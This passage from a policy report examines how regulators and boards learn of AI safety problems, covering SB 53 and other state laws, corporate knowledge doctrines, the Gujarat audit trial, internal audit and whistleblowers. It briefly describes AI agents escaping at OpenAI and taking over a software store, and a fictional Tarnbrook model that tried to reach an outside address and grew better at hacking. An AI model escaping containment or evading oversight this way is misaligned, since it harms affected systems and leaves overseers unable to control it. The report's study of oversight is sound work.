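The California official has no obvious reason to investigate. Tarnbrook may have violated SB 53 by breaking its own framework, but the evidence is in documents the state doesn't receive. Tarnbrook's claim about the filter was misleading, though the law makes an exception for statements made reasonably and in good faith.

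The AI Office has a better chance of finding the problem because Tarnbrook gave its outside evaluator less access than the Code recommends. Kodama and Chen report that the Code recommends at least 20 business days and, where appropriate, versions of the model with minimal safeguards. Tarnbrook allowed five days and kept the filter running. An official who noticed the difference could ask for a longer test, which might reveal that the model had become better at hacking since March.

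Neither regulator would automatically learn about Ostrey. Ostrey didn't train the model and isn't Tarnbrook's affiliate, so SB 53 gives it no duties here. The Code requires Tarnbrook to tell companies that deploy its model how to report incidents, but an engineer at Ostrey would have little reason to report a disabled filter before it led to harm.

### Employees who can tell a regulator

Whistleblower law gives officials another way to learn what a summary omits. SB 53 protects "covered employees", whose jobs involve assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. A developer can't punish them for reporting a violation or a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. This protection applies to reports made to the attorney general, a federal authority, a manager or a colleague with authority to investigate. If an employee shows that a protected report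 contributed to her dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed her anyway.

The list leaves out journalists and outside evaluators. A safety researcher who took a concern to METR instead of the attorney general couldn't rely on this clause, even if METR understood the evidence better. That would matter for anyone in the position of the three researchers OpenAI dismissed in October 2026, though OpenAI denies dismissing them for raising concerns.

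The engineers at Tarnbrook Compute who saw the model's strange traffic probably aren't covered employees either, because they maintain networks and work for a different company from the developer. Kodama and Chen point out that California's general whistleblower law protects any employee who reports a suspected violation of a statute, but an engineer who thinks she has seen a network fault has no suspected violation to report.

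Large developers in California must also run an anonymous internal reporting process, send whistleblowers monthly updates, and share the reports with officers and directors every quarter. An officer or director accused in a report doesn't receive it through this process. Illinois copies most of these rules. New York's amended RAISE Act has no whistleblower clause, so employees there have to rely on the state's general law.

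In the EU, signatories promise not to retaliate against people who report systemic risks to the authorities. Since August 2026, employees whose contracts fall under EU law have also been entitled to enforceable protection from retaliation.

### What a company knows

California's 15-day reporting period starts when the developer "discovers" an incident, but the law doesn't specify whose discovery counts. If the agents' escapes at OpenAI before the Hugging Face attack had been reportable, the deadline would have been about 10 June counting from when one team first noticed them, or 20 July counting from when staff discovered the takeover of the software store. In New York and Illinois, the reporting period starts once the developer learns enough facts to reasonably believe that an incident has occurred. This makes it harder for a developer to delay reporting until it is certain, but these laws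 don't specify who must learn the facts either.

American criminal law usually decides whether a company is guilty by looking at what individual employees did and knew. Under *New York Central & Hudson River Railroad v. United States* (1909), a company can be guilty of a crime that an employee commits within the scope of the job and at least partly for the company's benefit. Prosecutors don't have to prove that a senior manager ordered it. But many crimes require knowledge or intent, and when a company divides work among employees, there may be no single employee who had either.

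The collective-knowledge doctrine tries to deal with this by adding together what different employees know. In *United States v. Bank of New England* (1987), a customer repeatedly withdrew more than $10,000 in cash by presenting several smaller cheques at once. The bank had to report withdrawals of that size but didn't. The trial judge told the jury that if three employees each knew one part of the reporting requirement, the bank knew all of it. The appeals court approved this instruction, reasoning that companies divide up knowledge and shouldn't escape liability by doing so.

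Other courts are more sceptical. In *United States v. Science Applications International Corporation* (2010), a case about false claims for government money, a federal appeals court held that separate employees' innocent knowledge could not be combined to show that the company knew a claim was false. The objection is reasonable, because the combined facts may amount to a fraud that no one at the company was aware of. Even in the bank's case, prosecutors had to prove wilfulness as well as knowledge, although the jury could infer wilfulness from flagrant indifference to the reporting rules.

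Dividing staff between legal entities makes this harder still. At Tarnbrook, the subsidiary employs the engineers who saw the traffic, while the parent employs the people who knew that the model's refusals were off. If they all worked for one company, a court that accepted the doctrine could combine their knowledge. Because they don't, the court would first have to decide whether the subsidiary's knowledge also belonged to the parent, for instance because the subsidiary was acting as its agent. Moving a department into a subsidiary can therefore reduce the knowledge that the law attributes to a company, even though its employees know as much as before. None of the three state laws treats a developer as knowing what its affiliates' staff know.

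### The directors' duty to find out

Directors can sometimes be held liable even if nobody told them about a problem. *In re Caremark* (1996), a Delaware case about a healthcare company, established that a board must make a good-faith effort to set up a system that informs it about legal compliance. In *Stone v. Ritter* (2006), Delaware's Supreme Court held that directors are liable if they utterly fail to create such a system, or create one and then consciously ignore it.

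Shareholder claims that directors failed to oversee a company rarely succeed because shareholders have to show that the directors acted in bad faith, not just carelessly. Two exceptions involved safety. In *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019), the Delaware Supreme Court allowed a claim against directors of Blue Bell, an ice cream maker whose contaminated products killed three people, because the board allegedly had no system for monitoring food safety. In 2021 a Delaware judge let a similar claim proceed over the Boeing 737 MAX. Boeing's directors settled for $237.5 million, which their insurers paid.

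OpenAI Group and Anthropic are both Delaware companies, so their directors have the *Caremark* duty of oversight. SB 53 probably strengthens this duty, because courts apply it more readily to breaches of law than to bad business decisions, and a large developer can now break the law by departing from its own framework. The quarterly reports from whistleblowers would also make it harder for directors to claim they had no warning.

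*Caremark* does more to make boards ask for information than to ensure the information is right. Tarnbrook's directors had a safety committee and received its recommendation, so a court would probably find that they made an effort, even though their slide omitted the condition that made the release safe. The duty also helps regulators only indirectly. Shareholders bring these cases on the company's behalf, and Delaware law gives them a limited right to inspect the company's records before suing. An attorney general may read the court documents years after the decision.

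### Export rules that follow ownership

US export controls show how a regulator can respond directly to the use of subsidiaries. The Commerce Department keeps an Entity List of organisations that need a licence to receive certain American goods and technology, including advanced AI chips. For years, listing a company didn't automatically cover its legally separate subsidiaries. Officials could add a subsidiary to the list, but its owner could then set up another.

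The department's affiliates rule, which took effect on 29 September 2025, extended the restrictions to any foreign company in which listed organisations hold a combined stake of 50% or more, directly or through other companies. If one listed company owns 30% of a chip buyer and another owns 25%, the buyer is restricted even though neither controls it alone. SB 53 counts an affiliate's revenue but places no duties on the affiliate, whereas this rule restricts the affiliate itself.

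The rule moved much of the detection work to exporters, who have to find out who owns their customers. An exporter that can't establish the ownership must resolve the doubt or apply for a licence. A fixed threshold is easy to apply once the facts are clear, but it doesn't cover a buyer that is 49% owned by listed companies. Exporters are still supposed to treat such a stake as a warning sign.

After a trade agreement with China, the department suspended the affiliates rule from 10 November 2025. The suspension was due to end on 9 November 2026, so the rule applies again in December unless the department extended the suspension. A separate 2023 rule, which the suspension didn't affect, requires a licence to sell advanced chips to companies whose ultimate parent has its headquarters in China, even if the subsidiary buying the chips is in another country.

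## Evidence on audits, internal control and whistleblowing

Most laws on AI developers rely on what a company writes about itself, so they reveal little unless somebody checks or contradicts it. Auditors, internal control staff and whistleblowers can all do this. Economists have tested one kind of audit in a large randomised trial, though it involved factories rather than AI developers. Support for the other remedies comes mainly from case studies and experience in other industries.

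### Auditors the factories didn't choose

In 1996, the Indian state of Gujarat made environmental audits compulsory for its more polluting factories. Each factory hired and paid its own auditor, who measured pollution three times a year and reported to the state's pollution regulator. An auditor could lose its certificate for false reports, and could audit the same factory for at most three years in a row.

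Factories paid about 24,000 rupees (then roughly $480) for an audit on average, but a proper audit of a typical textile factory cost about 40,000 rupees. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) infer in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* that auditors often hadn't taken all the readings they reported.

In 2009 and 2010, researchers tested a new audit system on 473 factories around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat, randomly choosing about half to use it. They assigned each of these factories an auditor at random and paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees from a central fund. Engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the auditors' readings without warning. In the second year, auditors' pay depended on how closely their readings matched the colleges', ranging from 35,000 rupees per audit for the least accurate quarter to 52,500 for the most accurate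 half.

The colleges also repeated some readings at factories under the old system, so the two sets of readings could be compared directly. "Just under the limit" in the table means 75% to 100% of the limit.

| | Old system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Share of all readings that auditors falsely reported as within the limit | 29% | About 5% |
| Auditors' readings of airborne particles that were just under the limit | 73% | 39% |
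| Colleges' readings of airborne particles that were just under the limit | 19% | 14% |

The new system therefore cut false reports of compliance by about 80%. Some dishonesty probably remained, since auditors still found far more readings just under the limit than the colleges did.

The improvement wasn't due to better auditors. In the second year, 15 of the 34 audit firms worked under both systems at once, and those 15 reported higher pollution where the new rules applied.

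The factories' average pollution also fell by 0.21 standard deviations, a measure of how widely readings vary. The dirtiest factories made most of the cuts, probably because the regulator punished extreme pollution hardest. The share of readings within the limit rose by less than three percentage points, which could be due to chance. The average is also sensitive to a few very dirty factories under the old system, and capping the most extreme readings reduces the estimated drop to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations.

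Duflo and colleagues can't say how much each part of the new system contributed, because they introduced the parts as a package. Reported pollution jumped when accuracy began to affect pay, which suggests the bonus mattered. But they doubt every part would work alone. Without repeat readings, for example, an assigned auditor could take both the higher fee and a bribe. According to IGC's *Innovative regulations to reduce pollution*, Gujarat adopted random assignment, fixed or centrally paid fees, and random checks in January 2015.

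More inspections don't always achieve much. In a companion experiment, reported in *The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (2018), Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues doubled the rate of inspections, choosing the extra ones at random, and factories complied only slightly more. When officials chose which factories to inspect, they visited half of them less than once a year and might visit those they expected to pollute most ten times. In the paper's simulations, inspections chosen by officials cut pollution three times as much as the same number of random ones, even though the officials had poor information. It therefore makes sense to assign auditors at random but send inspectors where officials suspect problems.

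### What an AI audit would have to copy

In an AI audit modelled on the Gujarat trial, someone other than the developer would choose the evaluator, and a central fund would pay a fee that covered the cost of the work. A second team would repeat some of the tests, and evaluators whose results were inaccurate would lose money or future work. Current arrangements mostly lack these features. OpenAI chose the four organisations that now work inside it. Illinois will forbid fees that depend on an audit's result, but an auditor can still hope that the same developer will hire it again.

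Random assignment works best with many auditors. Gujarat had 42 audit firms in the first year of the trial, while few organisations can evaluate a frontier model. Random checks also work best when each auditor does a lot of work. If an auditor falsifies ten readings and colleges repeat each with a probability of 20%, they have an 89% chance of repeating at least one (1 − 0.8^10). At the same rate, an evaluator that falsifies its only audit of the year has an 80% chance of escaping a check. With so few AI developers, a regulator would have to repeat most audits to deter evaluators as strongly.

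A test should be easier to repeat on an AI model than at a factory, because a developer can save an exact copy of the model, whereas a factory's pollution can change in the ten days between two visits. But repeating a test on an old copy can confirm a result that no longer matters. At Tarnbrook, the fictional developer, a second team that tested the March copy would have confirmed the safety team's findings and missed everything the model learned afterwards. The second team would have to choose which copy to test, and ideally take it from the service that customers use.

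Gujarat's regulator also had numerical limits and used its powers. About a tenth of the factories in the study had their electricity, water or another utility cut off at least once in the year before the trial. An honest report about an AI model may have less effect if it goes only to the developer, or if the standard is a phrase such as "adequate safeguards" with no measurable definition.

### Auditors who work for the board

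A company can also build checks into its own structure. The Institute of Internal Auditors, a professional body, promotes the three lines model, which divides responsibility for risk among three groups of staff. The people who do the work manage its everyday risks. Risk and compliance specialists advise and challenge them. Internal auditors examine both groups and report to the board.

At an AI developer, researchers and engineers would manage everyday risks, and a safety team might advise and challenge them. Jonas Schuett argues in *Frontier AI Developers Need an Internal Audit Function* that developers should add internal auditors. He thinks these auditors could find risk controls that don't work, give directors more accurate information about risks, and serve as a contact for whistleblowers.

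This would have helped at Tarnbrook. An internal auditor wouldn't have needed to understand hacking to notice that the tests were older than the model on sale. The parent company could also have ordered its subsidiary to give the auditor its tickets, so the legal boundary between them wouldn't have mattered much. Checking the filter at Ostrey, the cloud partner, would have been harder.

Internal audit works less well when directors don't want to hear about problems. The auditor is an employee, may own shares, and usually has no duty to tell a regulator what the board has ignored, so the board's independence matters too. At OpenAI, an audit team could report to the Safety and Security Committee, which would give part-time directors their own staff, but three of the committee's likely members also sit on the company's board.

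Schuett's case rests on reasoning and established practice in other industries rather than on a trial at AI developers. The study of airline routes offers some indirect support, because it found that visits from headquarters mattered mainly where internal controls were weak.

### Checking a company against its own promises

*Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (Homewood, Williams and colleagues, 2025) explains how outside reviewers could check whether a developer follows its safety framework. The paper separates compliance from adequacy, which is whether the framework would keep people safe if followed. By May 2025, Anthropic and G42, a technology company in Abu Dhabi, had committed to commissioning compliance reviews.

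A vague promise is hard to check, so a reviewer may break it down into specific measures, called controls, that are either in place or not. If a company promises to keep a safety case accurate after release, the controls might include two named people who monitor it, a quarterly review of threats and a meeting after each release. The reviewer then tests a random selection of the controls. This makes the result less open to interpretation, but a company could hold every meeting without learning anything from them.

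The reviewer's findings also depend on which evidence the company provides. Homewood and colleagues divide the evidence into four levels, and the table shows how these levels apply to Tarnbrook.

| Level of evidence | Examples | What it could reveal at Tarnbrook |
|---|---|---|
| Structural | Organisation charts, board minutes, interviews with executives | A safety committee exists and recommended release |
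| Procedural | Internal reports, approval emails, request tickets | The safety tests predate six weeks of training |
| Operational | Staff interviews, meetings, questions to other companies | Four hundred researchers use the model; Ostrey has switched off the filter for businesses |
| Technical | Machine logs, monitoring tools, the reviewer's own tests | The model tried to reach an outside address and has become better at hacking |

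Under the paper's "minimalist" option, the review uses only structural evidence and delays no decisions, and the public learns only that it took place. Tarnbrook would probably pass. Under the "comprehensive" option, one of the four largest accounting firms works with specialists, using all four levels of evidence, and some decisions are delayed until the company complies in key areas.

Even the comprehensive option happens only every 12 months. If problems arise at random times during the year, the next review is six months away on average. A review before each major release would suit Tarnbrook better, but it could still come too late for internal deployment.

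Companies have a legitimate reason to limit the evidence reviewers see, because reviewers might leak model weights or security details. Homewood and colleagues cite a study that counted 247 security incidents linked to third parties at public companies between 2000 and 2020. They recommend precautions such as recording which files reviewers open and having reviewers read sensitive documents in a supervised room.

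### Why employees hold back from reviewers

Employees sometimes tell a reviewer things they haven't told senior management. But they may also withhold or alter information. Homewood and colleagues give several reasons for this, drawn largely from research on other kinds of organisation.

Some employees don't speak up because they fear retaliation from managers or colleagues, and others because they doubt it will change anything. Pay can also discourage them. The paper cites an experiment in which people acted dishonestly as a group when they shared the reward. A release that raises the value of employees' shares could have a similar effect at an AI developer.

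Employees may also worry about breaking a confidentiality agreement. The company faces its own legal risk, because a record that staff knew about a danger could later help prove negligence. If reviewers read internal messages, staff may discuss sensitive matters in ways that leave no record, so one review can reduce the evidence available to the next.

Homewood and colleagues suggest remedies such as anonymous surveys, private interviews and clear guidance on what confidentiality agreements allow. Such guidance would be particularly useful at OpenAI after its disputed dismissal of three safety researchers, two of whom had worked with outside organisations. Anonymity is harder to guarantee when only five people know about a problem, because a manager who reads the finding can easily guess who reported it.

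### Thirty people who spoke up

Whistleblowers can report a problem that no reviewer has thought to look for. In *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies*, Beri and Baker (2026) studied what motivates and deters whistleblowers. They randomly selected 30 cases from lists of well-known whistleblowers kept by Wikipedia and the Government Accountability Project, an American organisation. The cases date from 1978 to 2020 and cover 15 industries. For each case, they used news reports, interviews and academic work to fill in 58 categories of information.

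At least 90% of the whistleblowers worked for the organisation they reported, and about 80% of those insiders were mid-level employees or executives. Half first reported the problem inside their organisation and half outside. By their final report, at least 83% had gone outside. So organisations often had a chance to deal with the problem privately, but many of the people who first reported it internally later went outside.

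Seventeen of the 30 whistleblowers (57%) clearly suffered retaliation, and three others may have, which would bring the share to 67%. Between 20% and 30% unfairly lost their jobs, and at least four people received death threats. Only four sought anonymity, but anonymous whistleblowers are less likely to become famous enough for the lists.

At least 87% of the whistleblowers seemed to have a moral motive. Money motivated only 27%, but just four people used a legal process that could have paid them. Beri and Baker recommend rewards based on those of the US markets regulator, which gives whistleblowers 10–30% of the resulting penalty. The maximum penalty under California's AI law is $1 million, so the same percentages would give a whistleblower $100,000 to $300,000. A senior AI researcher could lose far more in pay and shares, so the reward might have to be a larger percentage, or the penalties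 much higher.

A regulator also needs enough staff to handle the reports. The markets regulator received about 24,980 tips in the 2024 financial year and rewarded 47 people. Many of them probably sent their tips in earlier years, so the figures are only a rough guide to how many reports officials have to read for each one that leads to a reward.

All 30 cases involve someone who spoke up and had an effect. The study therefore can't show how often people with the same knowledge stay silent, or whether whistleblowers have stronger morals than their silent colleagues. Beri and Baker looked for information about those colleagues but found too little to publish. The retaliation figure may also be too high for whistleblowers in general, if journalists prefer stories in which a company punishes someone.

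At least 90% of the whistleblowers knew the general nature and scale of the wrongdoing, perhaps because people rarely report something they only partly understand. If so, a company whose structure lets each employee see only part of the wrongdoing will have fewer whistleblowers, even if it never threatens anyone.

### When witnesses are few or loyal

Researchers who study how governments could verify agreements on AI consider a harder case, in which the organisation is determined to hide something. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) includes whistleblowing and staff interviews among six ways to check compliance. Both are fairly cheap and need no new technology. They rely on secrets being hard to keep in large groups, such as the 287 contributors listed in OpenAI's paper on GPT-4.

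But a violator could involve only a small group of carefully vetted people and keep them under surveillance. Baker and colleagues note that the likelihood of whistleblowing then depends on how many people know and how loyal they are, and the usefulness of interviews depends on how well those people can lie. They also expect AI agents to replace some of the people who could have spoken up.

AI projects and companies shouldn't take their staff's loyalty for granted. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) notes that people inside a secret project may themselves fear what they are building. Some OpenAI staff have publicly criticised the company's approach to safety.

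Compartmentalisation, or dividing up knowledge, causes a different problem, because even honest people can't reveal what they don't know. If an official asked the engineers at Tarnbrook Compute whether they had seen a safety violation, they could truthfully say no. Asking what unusual traffic they had blocked in March would get a more useful answer, but someone would then have to compare it with what the safety team knew about the test.

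Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, suggests regular signed statements from at least five employees in different divisions that no forbidden research is happening. This makes a deliberate lie riskier, since all the signatories have to agree to it. But if none of them knows about the research, they can all sign honestly, and an official may be wrongly reassured. Scher also proposes full-time auditors inside high-risk organisations, similar to the inspectors that the US has stationed at every nuclear power plant since 1978. A full-time auditor can ask follow-up questions and learn which teams never talk to each other. Scher presents these as candidate measures, and some aren't ready to use.

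### What company policies offer

OpenAI published its whistleblowing policy in October 2024, after a public controversy over non-disclosure agreements that seemed to require staff to get permission before raising concerns with regulators. OpenAI said it had never tried to prevent such reports. Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?* describes the policy as quite general, with little detail on how the company will protect whistleblowers. Reports also go through OpenAI's legal team, which would have to defend the company if a complaint became a lawsuit.

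In late 2025, Transformer reported that Anthropic was about to become the second major AI company to publish a whistleblowing policy. Alphabet and Meta didn't answer when it asked whether they would. Since January 2026, California has required large developers to run an anonymous reporting process.

Karl Koch, who founded an organisation that supports AI whistleblowers, wants companies to publish how many reports they receive and what happens to them. This would be more informative than a policy alone, but a company might receive no reports either because it has no problems or because its employees are too frightened to report them. Directors could learn more by sending a harmless test report through the system and timing how long it takes to reach them.

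### Which remedy for which problem

Audits, internal control and whistleblowing differ in whether they help when information gets lost, when someone hides it, or when a regulator doesn't know what to ask for.

| Remedy | Lost information | Deliberate deception | Must the regulator know what to ask for? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assigned auditors with repeat checks | Helps only if they measure the right thing | Strong, with evidence from a randomised trial on factories | Yes, to decide what they measure |
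| Internal audit | Strong, if auditors can search every department and subsidiary | Weak if the board is involved | No, but the findings may never reach the regulator |
| Third-party compliance review | Strong with logs and interviews, weak with documents alone | Moderate, since the company usually chooses the reviewer and the evidence | Partly; the framework supplies most of the questions |
| Interviews and signed statements | Moderate, if someone combines the answers | Weak against a small, loyal group | Yes |
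| Whistleblowing | Weak, because nobody may recognise the problem | Strong if one informed person is willing to speak | No |

Apart from the trial result, these ratings are judgements. For a company like Tarnbrook, where nobody lied, I would start with internal audit, because the missing facts were in the company's own tickets and reports. Internal audit would help much less if an executive had told staff to keep those facts from the board. In that case, an outside auditor with independent access to the logs, or an employee willing to report the instruction, would be more useful.

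A regulator can also use one remedy to direct another. An auditor can use a whistleblower's tip to decide which log to read, and an audit can give officials a reason to question staff. Outside road tests and then an employee's admission exposed Volkswagen's fraud in roughly this way.
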